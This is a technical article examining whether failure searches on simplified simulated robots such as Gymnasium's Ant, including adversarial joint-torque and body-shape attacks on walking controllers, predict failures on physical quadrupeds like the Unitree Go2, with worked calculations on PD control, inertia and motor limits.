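# Robustness results from simplified simulated robots and their validity for physical quadrupeds

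## Simulated robots, physical quadrupeds and what it means for a failure to transfer

A quadruped robot is a four-legged walking machine, typically about the size of a dog, sold for jobs such as industrial inspection and for university research. A program called the controller, or policy, keeps it upright by turning sensor readings into a command for each joint many times a second. Many controllers are now neural networks, which engineers usually train in a physics simulator, where falls can't damage hardware.

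Much of the testing also happens in simulation. Researchers look for a push, sensor fault or patch of ground that makes the simulated robot fall, often using a simplified body that no company sells. It is then unclear whether a physical robot would fall under the same conditions, and whether it would stay up wherever the simulated one did.

### From simulator to robot

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The controller issues commands, the simulator computes how the body moves, and a formula called the reward scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the network to make commands that led to high scores more likely.

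Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, give a typical example for the Go1, a small quadruped from the Chinese company Unitree. They ran 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card, and training took about three hours. Their network takes 48 numbers as input, including the trunk's velocity and tilt, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the user's speed command. It outputs a target angle for each of twelve joints 50 times per simulated second. The reward rises when the robot matches the commanded speed with a regular gait, and falls for slipping feet, high torques and knocks to the thighs.

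They then copied the network onto a real Go1 with no further training. The robot reached 2.0 metres per second and recovered from three kicks of increasing force, stumbling but never falling. With only three kicks, the test was more a demonstration than a measurement. The experimenters also estimated the strength of each kick only roughly, from the speed it gave the trunk, so it would be hard to reproduce the same kicks in the simulator for comparison.

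The target angles do not drive the motors directly. Between network and motor there is a feedback loop known as PD control (proportional-derivative control). UTIAS DSL, a robotics laboratory at the University of Toronto, writes the rule as

$$\tau = K_p\, e + K_d\, \dot{e}$$

where τ is the torque, e is the target angle minus the current angle, and ė is the rate at which that error changes. The first term works like a spring and the second like a damper. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits*, used gains of 30 and 0.65 on the Go2, the Go1's successor. With those gains, a motionless joint that is 0.1 radian (about six degrees) short of its target receives 3 newton-metres. If the joint is already closing in at 2 radians per second, damping takes off 1.3 and leaves 1.7. Other makers use the same scheme: Boston Dynamics' *Joint Control API (Beta)* offers a PD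 loop for every joint, with an optional extra torque on top.

Two further techniques help a controller transfer to hardware. System identification means fitting the simulator's parameters, such as masses, friction or delays, to measurements from a particular robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz did something close to this for the motors. They recorded joint movements on the real Go1 and trained a small network to predict torque from each joint's recent history, which they then added to the simulator. Before that, they had significant trouble getting controllers to work on the robot.

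Domain randomization deliberately leaves the parameters uncertain. The simulator draws new values for each simulated robot, so the controller has to cope with the whole range. Ding and colleagues varied the Go2's body mass by up to 1.5 kg either way and its friction between 0.3 and 2 times the default, and they added noise to the sensor readings. Their training used 2.46 billion samples, or about a year and a half of walking at 50 commands a second. The method is limited because engineers can only randomize effects that the simulator models.

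### Searching for failures

A failure search uses a simulator to look for disturbances that make a controller fail. In the usual arrangement, described by Stanford AI Lab in an overview of the field, a program called the adversary picks a sequence of disturbances, one for each time step, and runs the simulation. A cost function measures how close the system came to failing. For a walking robot, this might be the lowest height the trunk reached. The adversary changes the sequence and tries again until the system fails or the computing budget runs out. Some adversaries use general-purpose optimisers, and others are trained by reinforcement learning.

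The meaning of a result depends on the aim of the search. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish between finding any disturbance that causes a failure (falsification), finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification shows only that some sequence of pushes makes the simulated robot fall, and that sequence may be extremely unlikely to occur in use.

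Some searches are designed to find varied failures instead. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a program that builds a collection of simulated terrains on which the controller fails in different ways. Even a broad search covers only the kinds of disturbance its designers allowed, and Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how much confidence a search should give when it finds no failures.

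### Ant, the planar bodies and a commercial quadruped

Many of these studies use a simulated body called Ant. It is part of Gymnasium, the library of standard reinforcement learning tasks that succeeded OpenAI's Gym, and runs in the MuJoCo physics engine. Gymnasium's *Ant* page describes a torso that can move freely in space and four legs with two hinges each. The table compares Ant with the Go2, using figures from that page, Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI* and Ding and colleagues' controller.

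| | Ant | Unitree Go2 |
|---|---|---|
| Joints | 8, two per leg | 12, three per leg (hip, thigh, calf) |
| Controller output | a torque command per joint, between −1 and 1 | a target angle per joint, which a PD loop turns into torque |
| Controller input | 105 numbers, 78 of them external forces and torques on the body parts | 52 numbers: tilt, joint angles and speeds, last output, user commands, gait timing |
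| Mass | 0.91 kg | about 15 kg |
| Standing height | 75 cm | 40 cm |
| Training goal | run forward as fast as possible | match a commanded speed in a chosen gait |

Ant is nearly twice as tall as the Go2 and has about a sixteenth of its mass. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a physical copy of Ant at a third of the size, and they note in *The Open Ant* that ordinary materials would hardly allow such a light body at full scale. They add that the external forces among Ant's inputs are hard to measure on hardware. The third joint in each Go2 leg also matters, because it swings the leg outwards and lets the robot step sideways when shoved. Twelve joints are common among commercial quadrupeds. Spot, which weighs 32.5 kg, also has twelve, according to Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*.

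Ant's reward also differs from anything an engineer would want on a real robot. At each step it is

$$r = 1 + v_x - 0.5\,\lVert u \rVert^2 - 0.0005\,\lVert F \rVert^2$$

where the 1 is a bonus for staying "healthy", v_x is forward speed, u is the list of eight torque commands and F holds the contact forces. Before squaring, Gymnasium clips each of the 78 force values to between −1 and 1, so the last term can never cost more than about 0.04 per step. An Ant can therefore slam its feet into the ground almost for free. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz penalised foot forces partly to protect the robot from damage.

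Ant's default definition of "healthy" can miss falls. By default, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, and ends early only if the simulation's values stop being finite or the height of the torso's centre leaves the range of 0.2 to 1.0 metres. The torso is half a metre across, so an Ant lying on its back with its torso on the floor has its centre at about 0.25 metres and still counts as healthy.

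Ant is simplified, but it moves in three dimensions, and readers often confuse it on this point with HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* overview lists those three under "2D Runners" and Ant separately as a 3D quadruped. The overview also calls HalfCheetah a "2d quadruped", which may add to the confusion, because HalfCheetah has only one front leg and one back leg. Gymnasium's *Hopper* has a single leg, and Gymnasium's *Walker2D* is a biped.

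The state variables show how each simulated torso can move. A free body can move in six ways: forwards, sideways, up, and in roll, pitch and yaw. Ant's state contains 14 velocities, six for the torso and eight for the joints. The state in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* contains nine, six for the joints and three for forward motion, vertical motion and pitch. Walker2d's torso has the same three.

A planar body with four legs would have the same restriction, however carefully the legs were modelled. It could pitch onto its nose or sink to the ground, but it could not roll over, turn off course or fall sideways, so no search on it could find those failures. The user commands for both Unitree controllers above consist of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and a planar body can carry out only the first. A planar body also has no left or right side. A trot, in which diagonal pairs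 of legs move together, would therefore look the same as a pace, in which the two legs on each side move together, because each pair has one front leg and one back leg. A weak motor in the left front leg, which would tip or twist a real robot to one side, would have the same effect in the plane as a weak motor in the right front leg.

Planar benchmarks also have their own definitions of failure. A HalfCheetah episode never ends early, even when the body lands on its back, whereas a Walker2d episode ends when the torso drops too low or tilts by more than one radian. Up to version 4, Walker2d's left foot had about twice the friction of its right, so a failure search on those versions could have found falls that depend on the mismatch. Gymnasium removed the mismatch in version 5.

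### Reality gap and performance gap

Differences of this kind between simulator and world make up the reality gap. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, split it mainly into a dynamics part and a perception part:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,u)\sim \text{real}}\big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,u)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,u)\big)\big]$$

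$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \text{real}}\big[\,D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and u is the command. T gives the probabilities of the next state, O gives the probabilities of the sensor readings, and D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. The formula measures how much the simulator and the real world differ in what happens next, averaged over the situations that come up in reality.

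The gap is averaged over situations that really occur. If the data come from ordinary walking, it can look small even though the simulator is badly wrong about a robot that is skidding or half tipped over. This matters for failure searches because an adversary steers the robot towards those states.

The performance gap concerns one controller, π, and its results in the two places:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \lvert J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\rvert$$

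J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The two gaps need not occur together. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that researchers cannot remove the reality gap entirely and do not need to, because a controller that tolerates the differences will do about as well on the robot. But a controller can also score well in simulation by exploiting errors in the simulated physics, then fail on the physical robot.

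Even a performance gap of zero between simulation and hardware is little evidence that failures transfer. If performance is measured by fall rate instead of reward, and a robot falls under 20 of 100 test conditions in simulation and 20 of the same 100 on hardware, the gap is zero even if the two sets of 20 have no conditions in common.

### Four outcomes for one condition

Comparing the simulator and the robot condition by condition is more informative. A condition might be a sideways push of a given strength at a given moment in the stride, on a given floor. A tester tries it in the simulator and on the robot, using the same definition of a fall in both. If the simulator used Ant's default rule and a human observer judged the robot, some of the disagreements would come from the different definitions. Each condition then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether the robot fell in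 the simulator, in the physical test, in both or in neither. The numbers below are invented, for 100 conditions.

| | Robot falls | Robot stays up |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated robot falls** | a = 18 | b = 12 (spurious failures) |
| **Simulated robot stays up** | c = 6 (missed failures) | d = 64 |

The reproduction rate, or precision, is the share of simulated failures that also occur on the robot. In the table, it is a/(a+b) = 18/30, or 60%. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of the robot's failures that the simulation also produced. It is a/(a+c) = 18/24, or 75%.

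A claim that a robot is vulnerable should come with the reproduction rate, because reporting that a search found 30 ways to topple a robot implies that most of them would work on the physical machine. In this example, 12 would not. One reproduced case is enough to show merely that the robot *can* fall in a certain way. A claim of robustness needs the detection rate, because surviving every test in simulation is reassuring only to the extent that whatever makes the physical robot fall would also make the simulated one fall. In this example, a quarter of the physical robot's failures did not occur in the simulator.

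The obvious experiment is to replay the simulated failures on hardware, but this supplies only the first of these, because it fills in only a and b. The six missed failures are among the 70 conditions that the simulated robot passed, which few researchers have a reason to try on an expensive physical robot. Testing 20 of those 70 at random would find, on average, fewer than two of the six.

Both rates also depend on which conditions are on the list. Adding 50 shoves strong enough to topple any robot, simulated or real, raises the count a to 68, reproduction to 85% and detection to 92%, although the simulator is no better than before. An adversary can bias the list in the other direction. It succeeds whenever a disturbance topples the simulated robot, even if that happens only because of an error in the contact physics, so a list of its best finds may well contain more spurious failures than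 a list of random pushes.

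## The joint-torque attack on the simulated Ant

In *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), of Chiba University in Japan, trained a controller to make the simplified Ant robot walk forwards, then kept the controller unchanged while a search program altered the strength of the joints. The changes were meant to represent faults rather than sabotage, since a motor can deliver more or less torque than commanded if engineers modelled it wrongly or part of it has failed. Otomo and colleagues argue that if a simulated search can find the torque errors that a controller can't handle, engineers can diagnose the weakness before a robot falls.

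### Eight numbers per run

The attack multiplies each torque command by a constant:

$$a'_{i,t} = (1 + \delta_i)\,a_{i,t}, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Here a is the controller's command for joint i at time step t, and a′ is the torque the joint receives. With δ = 0.4 the joint receives 40% more torque than commanded, and with δ = −0.4 it receives 40% less. The limit ε applies to every joint, so at ε = 0.5 each joint receives between 0.5 and 1.5 times its commanded torque.

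Ant has eight joints, so one perturbation is a list of eight numbers. These numbers stay the same for the whole run, because a modelling error or a damaged part changes little during a walk. This keeps the search small, since separate values for each of 1,000 time steps would require 8,000 numbers. It also limits the faults the search can represent. Scaling a command of zero still gives zero, so the attack can't reproduce a joint that drags or responds late, and with ε at 0.5 it can't switch a motor off.

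The adversary looks for the perturbation with the lowest average reward over 100 runs:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \bar{C}(\delta) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=1}^{100} C^{(m)}(\delta)$$

C is the total reward of one run. Runs with the same δ differ because the starting position varies and the controller's commands are partly random. The adversary uses only the reward and no information from inside the neural network, so this "black-box" attack could be applied to any controller.

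### Differential evolution

The main search method is differential evolution, a general-purpose optimiser that Rainer Storn and Kenneth Price published in 1997. It keeps a population of candidate answers and improves them by combining them. For Ant, Otomo and colleagues used 120 candidates:

1. **Start.** The program draws 120 perturbations at random, each with eight numbers between −ε and ε.
2. **Mutation.** For each candidate, it takes the best perturbation so far and adds a multiple of the difference between two randomly chosen candidates: v = δ_best + F(δ_r1 − δ_r2), with F drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.
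3. **Crossover.** It builds a trial perturbation by taking each number from the mutant v with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the old candidate. One number, picked at random, always comes from the mutant, so on average about six of the eight do.
4. **Clipping.** It moves any number outside the range back to −ε or ε.
5. **Selection.** It runs the simulation 100 times with the trial perturbation, which replaces the old candidate if its average reward is no higher.

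Each pass through steps 2 to 5 is one generation. Suppose that, for one joint, the best perturbation has a value of +0.45, the two random candidates have +0.30 and −0.10, and F is 0.8. The mutant's value is then 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.77, which clipping reduces to 0.50. As the differences between candidates shrink, the search automatically takes smaller steps.

The experimenters compared differential evolution with two simpler methods. Random search repeatedly draws new perturbations and keeps the one that lowers the reward most. Numerical gradient descent changes one joint's δ at a time to measure the effect on the reward, then moves all eight in the direction that lowers it. Each step requires nine averages, or 900 runs. Each method had 1,250 minutes, about 21 hours. Differential evolution found the lowest reward and reached it fastest.

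### Results on Ant

The experimenters then ran Ant another 1,000 times at each ε from 0 to 0.5, in steps of 0.1. The new runs matter because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually low partly by luck. Reward dropped markedly at ε = 0.3 and above.

The 2022 study shows this as box plots. A follow-up from the same group, *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024), gives exact figures. It applied the same attack at ε = 0.5 to controllers trained by several methods. PPO (which the 2022 study also used), SAC and TD3 learn by trial and error in the simulator, while offline methods learn only from a fixed set of recorded walking. Each figure for PPO, SAC and TD3 is the average reward over 1,000 runs.

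| Training method | No perturbation | Random δ | Adversarial δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,698 | 4,975 | 2,654 |
| SAC | 6,070 | 4,226 | 942 |
| TD3 | 5,154 | 3,349 | 685 |
| Offline (mean of three methods) | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |

Random torque errors of up to 50% reduced the PPO controller's reward by 13%, while the errors found by the search reduced it by 53%. Testing only random errors would have made the controller seem much safer than it was. The table also shows that vulnerability depends heavily on training. The body is the same in every row, so a finding that Ant is vulnerable applies only to particular controllers on Ant.

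Even the adversarial perturbation had inconsistent effects. The PPO controller's reward under attack had a standard deviation of 1,748 points across runs, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 175 points, and an average over 1,000 runs about 55.

The strongest perturbation in the 2022 study changed the torque at one leg's two joints by only −1% and +9%, but increased it at the other six joints by 33% to 49%. According to Gymnasium's joint names, the least affected leg is the front left and the most affected is the back right. Most of the 120 candidates in the last generation also concentrated on the back right leg. Otomo and colleagues concluded from animations that Ant pushes mostly with this leg, so the extra torque drives the body upwards too hard and the robot tends to fall.

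All six large errors made the joints stronger, although the search also allowed negative values of δ, which weaken them. Worn motors are normally weaker, so the result is more relevant to modelling error, which can be positive or negative, than to wear. Restricting the search to negative values would have tested worn motors directly, but the study reports no such search.

### What a lower reward means

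The results are reported as rewards, which don't distinguish falling from walking slowly. An undisturbed PPO run earns about 5.7 points per step, so a robot that walks normally for 466 steps and then falls, ending the run, scores about 2,650. A robot that stays upright for all 1,000 steps but moves more slowly can score the same. The animations show that falls happened, but not how often.

On a quadruped with a more elaborate reward than the Ant's, an attack can lower the reward without making the robot fall. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained one adversary only to lower the controller's reward. It made the simulated robot track its commanded speed badly and use more torque, but it did not make the robot fall.

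Ant's rule for ending a run adds to the uncertainty because it counts a robot on its back as healthy. *oIRL* (2020) gives the same height limits for an earlier version of Ant, so the attacked robots could also have carried on upside down. The offline controllers' scores suggest something similar. A robot whose run ended after a second would score close to zero. To reach −1,280, it has to keep going for a long time while losing points at almost every step, either by moving backwards or by losing more to torque penalties than it gains in rewards. A robot thrashing on its back would fit, although Ayabe and colleagues don't report its posture.

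Other researchers have changed the rule. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which treats a flipped Ant as unable to recover, also checks whether the torso is upside down. *SafeExplorer* (2026) raises the lower height limit to 0.3 metres, high enough to detect an Ant lying flat on its torso. Either change would have brought the 2022 results closer to a count of falls.

Part of the lost reward may come from a larger torque penalty rather than worse walking. Ant's reward subtracts half the sum of the squared torques, and Otomo and colleagues' equations use the torques after the attack has scaled them. If every command had size 0.5, the penalty would normally be 1 point per step, rising to about 1.79 under the strongest perturbation. Over 1,000 steps, the robot would lose an extra 790 points or so even if it walked exactly as before, which is about a quarter of the PPO controller's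 drop in the table. The true share depends on the size of the commands, which neither study reports.

This version of Ant also has a known fault, but it matters less. In the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, pratikac found that contact forces always read zero with MuJoCo 2.0. The simulated ground still holds the robot up, but 84 of the controller's 111 inputs carry no information, and the penalty for hard contacts disappears. Otomo and colleagues don't give their MuJoCo version, so it's unclear whether the fault affected them. If it did, the scores would hardly change, because clipping keeps that penalty tiny. The larger effect would be that the controller learned to walk without contact information. Comparisons within one version remain fair, as a commenter on the bug report pointed out, and the attack is such a comparison.

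### The same search over body shapes

The group also used differential evolution to change the robot's body instead of its torques. *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots* (Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto, 2022) changed the length or thickness of each body part by up to 1, 5 or 10%. Length changes of at most 5% cut Ant's reward by 60%. This controller drove Ant forwards with its right front and left back legs. In the worst case, the attack mostly lengthened those two legs and mostly shortened the other two, and the body started to pitch back and forth. Changes in thickness had no significant effect.

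The paper suggests that rust, dirt and dents could change a real robot's shape. But 5% is a large change in length. On a 20-centimetre lower leg it is one centimetre, which anyone could check with a ruler. The result is more useful as a warning about simulation, because it shows how much a controller's score can depend on body dimensions that a modeller might enter slightly wrong.

### The humanoid that appeared unaffected

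Otomo and colleagues also ran their torque attack on Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body with 17 joints. Humanoid's reward stayed about the same at every ε, and differential evolution did no better than random search. They concluded that Humanoid is robust and offered two possible explanations. One is that Humanoid falls many times during training and so learns how not to fall, whereas Ant stands easily on four legs. The other is that Humanoid's joint torques may have less effect on its walking because it has fewer feet on the ground.

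They tested neither idea. The one about training is plausible, and a later study gives it some support. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) gave an offline-trained Ant controller another million steps of training in the simulator. On a scale where 0 is a controller acting at random and 100 is an expert, the original controller scored −21.0 under attack at ε = 0.5. Extra training without torque errors raised this to 32.9, with random errors to 56.2, and with adversarial errors to 91.6. Training with torque errors clearly helped, though extra training without them produced nearly half of the total gain. Ayabe and colleagues note that their method covers only constant scaling, not delays or motors that hit their limits.

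The explanation about feet is harder to accept. A walking biped often stands on one leg, and if that leg pushes too hard, no other leg is on the ground to correct it.

The scoring may also understate the damage. At each step, Humanoid receives a bonus of 5 points plus 3 points for each metre per second of speed. Halving its speed from 1 metre per second would cut its reward by about 19%, while halving Ant's speed from 4.7 metres per second would cut its reward by about 41%. More frequent falls would still lower Humanoid's score, so its flat score is some evidence that it kept its balance, but not that it walked as well as before.

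The search was also less thorough for Humanoid. Its population of 255 candidates needs 25,500 runs per generation, 2.1 times as many as Ant's, but the search had only 1.8 times as much time. The 17 joints could have a weakness that neither method found.

Other evidence suggests that humanoids are no safer in general. In Azakami and colleagues' experiments, the simulated humanoid was the most fragile of the three bodies tested. Changes of 1% in length or thickness significantly reduced its reward, and changes of 10% removed almost all of it. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) reports a simulated test on TOCABI, a full-size humanoid robot that also exists as hardware. A controller trained with domain randomization stopped walking altogether once the simulated joints had a springiness that its training had left out. *Booster Lab*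 (2026), which presents a training system for the Booster T1 humanoid, measured the real motors' torque limits before training anything. A simulated humanoid's ability to keep its reward under 50% torque errors is no reason to expect a physical one to tolerate such errors.

### Why use a simplified body

The main argument for searching in simulation is the number of runs the search needs. For Ant, one generation requires 100 runs for each of 120 candidates, or 12,000 runs. A full run lasts 50 seconds, so one generation on a physical robot would take about 167 hours of continuous walking, not counting time for charging, repairs and putting the robot back on its feet. The 2024 study used 30 generations, which at 100 runs per candidate would take 360,000 runs and nearly seven months. Many of those runs would also involve deliberately driving the motors too hard.

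Running the search on physical robots would be even less realistic for body shapes. For Ant, Azakami and colleagues used 26 candidates in each of 100 generations, so a workshop would have to build up to 2,600 slightly different robots.

Ant is also free and runs on ordinary computers, and many groups use it, so others can repeat an attack or try a defence on the same simulated robot. The three studies from 2022 to 2025 could build on each other partly because they all used Ant.

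But these costs are mainly a reason to prefer simulation to hardware, and a weaker reason to prefer Ant to a detailed model of a commercial robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz trained with enough simulated Go1s in parallel that 12,000 runs would fit into three batches. A small laboratory could now easily run a search over eight or twelve joint errors on a commercial robot's model, which would remove several of the doubts about Ant without changing the search method.

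### The published objection

Shi and colleagues, who went on to test their own attacks on a physical ANYmal quadruped, criticised the Ant study. They wrote that "extreme joint torque failures are uncommon in real-world settings", that the analysis used a simplified body, and that nobody had validated the results on an actual robot.

Every harmful perturbation in the Ant study made the simulated robot fail, but nobody knows whether it would do the same to a physical robot. Each might expose a real weakness or cause a failure that occurs only in simulation. Ant also has no PD loop between its controller and its joints, and such a loop changes how a torque error affects the motion.

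Shi and colleagues give no failure statistics for the claim about rarity, so it needs more care. Many researchers think joint faults are worth preparing for. *FT-WBC* (2026), a study of fault-tolerant control for legged robots with arms, cites at least ten earlier works on faulty joints or weakened motors, though this shows interest in the problem rather than how often it occurs. How much a rare fault matters also depends on where the robot works. An earlier paper from the Chiba group, *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto, 2021), was written with remote and extreme environments in mind, where repair may be impossible.

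Still, the particular fault that the search found looks unlikely. Suppose, generously, that each joint's error is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −50% and +50%. The chance that those same six joints would all be at least 33% too strong is then 0.17 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 41,000. Other patterns would do damage too, but the random errors in the 2024 study reduced the PPO controller's reward by only 13% on average. Ayabe and colleagues chose an ε of 0.5 for Ant because it pushed the reward of some controllers below zero, not because anyone had measured motors that far off.

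The best argument for the attack's realism is that a single modelling error could produce six large errors in the same direction. A robot's motors are often all the same model, so one wrong constant in the simulator would make every joint too strong or too weak together. But that would also affect the front leg that the attack leaves unchanged, and neither study reports what happens to Ant when all eight joints are off by the same amount.

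Below ε = 0.3, even the worst errors the search found caused no marked loss of reward on Ant. For an engineer whose motors stay within 10 or 20% of their model, this is the more relevant result. Whether a physical quadruped would tolerate such errors equally well depends on effects in its motors, joints and feet that Ant doesn't have.

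## Physical effects that simplified bodies leave out, and how they are measured

Ant doesn't simulate motors, sensor errors or the delay between sensing and acting, all of which are present in a physical robot. Some of these missing effects help a real robot stay upright, so a search on Ant finds falls that wouldn't happen on the hardware. Others make real robots fall, and a search on Ant can't find those falls. Engineers can measure most of these effects on a particular robot and add them to its simulator.

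### Mass and size

Ant's torso is 0.50 metres across and the whole body weighs 0.91 kilograms. The physical copy that Lupu and colleagues built has a torso of 0.15 metres, or 0.3 times the width. Volume grows with the cube of length, so at equal density the copy would weigh

$$0.91 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.025\ \text{kg}$$

or about 25 grams. With eight geared motors and its electronics on board, it actually weighs 1.20 kilograms, nearly 50 times as much. A full-size Ant with the copy's density would weigh about 44 kilograms.

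Ant is so light that pushes look more dangerous than they would be for a physical quadruped. A force of 10 newtons lasting a tenth of a second changes Ant's speed by 1.1 metres per second, but a 15-kilogram Go2's by only 0.07 metres per second. If a search on Ant produced a list of dangerous pushes in newtons, most of them would not be dangerous to a Go2. Stating each push as a multiple of body weight removes much of this error.

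Ant's height has the opposite effect, because a taller robot tips over more slowly. A robot tipping over its feet behaves roughly like an upside-down pendulum, whose tilt grows about 2.7-fold every √(h/g) seconds, where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravity. If h is taken as the standing height, this time is 0.28 seconds for Ant and 0.20 seconds for the Go2. The Go2 therefore has about a quarter less time to put a foot out, and could fall after a stumble from which Ant recovers.

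A robot part's moment of inertia (how strongly it resists changes in rotation) is harder to measure than its mass. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, took apart a Minitaur, a small quadruped from Ghost Robotics, then weighed each part and located its centre of mass. They estimated the inertias by assuming that each part had uniform density. Because they trusted these estimates less than the measured masses, they varied inertia by 50% during training and mass by 20%.

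A swing test measures inertia directly. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, let the thigh of Tytan, a 52-kilogram research quadruped at ETH Zurich, swing freely from a pivot and timed it. The inertia about the centre of mass is

$$I = \frac{m g r}{(2\pi f)^2} - m r^2$$

where m is the mass, r the distance from the pivot to the centre of mass and f the number of swings per second. For a thigh of 3.775 kilograms, with r at 0.30 metres and f at 0.82, this gives 0.418 − 0.340, or about 0.079 kg·m². The design drawings gave 0.023. The result is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it has an error of about 0.032, and the drawings are less than two standard errors away. Still, the drawings could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

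In many robots a linkage of bars drives the knee, but some simulators replace it with a plain chain of hinges because that is easier to simulate. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, applied torques at many frequencies to a real leg of this kind and measured how it responded. With the knee at a right angle, the hinge model had a hip inertia of 0.041 kg·m², compared with 0.072 kg·m² for the real leg. It also understated the coupling between hip and knee by a factor of ten. When the leg moved in the air, correcting the model reduced the error in simulated joint position by about 81% and in torque by about 82%. A simulated leg with too little inertia swings too fast for a given torque, which makes recovery steps look easier and tends to hide failures.

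### Sensing, commands and the torque attack

The physical copy's controller receives 24 numbers instead of Ant's 105: eight joint angles, eight joint speeds, three rotation rates and three accelerations of the torso, and two numbers for the direction of the goal. These inputs don't include forward speed, height or forces on the legs. The controller outputs target joint positions rather than torques.

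A controller trained on Gymnasium's Ant therefore can't run on the copy, so researchers can't replay its failures there. They would have to train a new controller and repeat the search. Lupu and colleagues note that users can switch the copy to torque commands, but that wouldn't supply the missing sensor readings.

Position commands also change what a torque error does. Suppose the motor multiplies every torque by 1 + δ, as in Otomo and colleagues' attack. With a PD loop between network and motor, the joint receives

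$$(1+\delta)\,\tau = (1+\delta)K_p\,e + (1+\delta)K_d\,\dot{e}$$

A motor that delivers 30% too little torque thus behaves like a healthy motor with both gains 30% lower. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used a proportional gain of 20 newton-metres per radian on the Go2. If a joint with that gain holds still under a load of 8 newton-metres, the damping term is zero and the position error is the load divided by the gain:

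$$e = \frac{8}{20} = 0.40\ \text{rad}, \qquad e_{\delta=-0.3} = \frac{8}{0.7\times 20} \approx 0.57\ \text{rad}$$

The weakened joint sags by another 0.17 radians, about ten degrees, and then holds. On Ant, the same fault would reduce a commanded torque of 8 newton-metres to 5.6, and the joint would keep sagging until the network issued its next command 0.05 seconds later.

Excess torque, which caused most of the damage in the Ant study, also has less effect under PD control. At δ = 0.4, an Ant joint that should just balance 8 newton-metres receives 11.2, and the surplus drives the leg straight. With the PD loop, the joint moves only until its error shrinks to 0.29 radians, a change of about 6.5 degrees. Stiffer loops reduce the effect of torque faults further. At a gain of 160, losing 30% of the torque adds only 0.02 radians of error.

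Many of the falls that the attack caused on Ant would therefore probably not happen on a position-controlled robot. But this calculation only covers a robot standing still. In motion, excess torque also makes the joint respond faster, and if the position-control loop has a delay, the joint may oscillate. Ant has neither the loop nor the delay, so it can't reproduce this failure.

Ordinary training already covers much of the attack's range. Wu and colleagues varied the Go2's motor strength by up to 20% either way and its gains by up to 10%, so the effective proportional gain could range from 14.4 to 26.4. The lower end is close to the 30% loss in the example. Tan and colleagues varied motor strength by 20% in 2018. But random variation rarely produces the worst combination across all the joints, so searching for that combination within 20% would still be a useful test of a controller trained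 this way.

### Motor limits and joint friction

Simulators often treat a motor as a perfect source of torque. Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, give the equations for a real one:

$$\frac{di}{dt} = \frac{1}{L}\left(v - R\,i - k_e\,\omega\right), \qquad \tau = k_t\, i$$

Here i is the current, v the supplied voltage, R the resistance, L the inductance and ω the motor's speed, while k_e and k_t are motor constants. A spinning motor generates a voltage, k_e ω, that opposes the supply, so the torque it can produce falls as it speeds up.

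A motor with a 48-volt supply, a resistance of 1 ohm, and torque and back-EMF constants of 0.6 could draw 48 amps at a standstill and produce about 29 newton-metres. These are round numbers close to those of Tytan's hip motor. At 40 radians per second, the back-EMF is 24 volts and the available torque falls to about 14 newton-metres. At 80 radians per second, the available torque is zero. A simulated robot without this limit can swing a leg forward quickly at full torque to catch itself, so it survives pushes that would topple a real one. The limit also makes some attacks physically impossible, because a motor already near its maximum torque can't deliver 40% more.

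Bao and colleagues also warn that a real motor's torque lags behind the command. How much the lag matters depends on the motor. Bjelonic and colleagues found that the torque of Tytan's hip drive followed commands well up to 25 cycles per second, the fastest movement that a network issuing 50 commands per second can produce. The voltage and current limits matter much more than the lag for that drive.

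Early work on the Minitaur, which has eight actuated joints like Ant, showed how much a motor model can matter. Tan and colleagues found that controllers which walked well in simulation often left the real robot sinking to the ground or unable to lift its feet. The real motors' torque levelled off at high currents, which the simulator didn't model. Tan and colleagues added a curve for this effect and a model of the delay.

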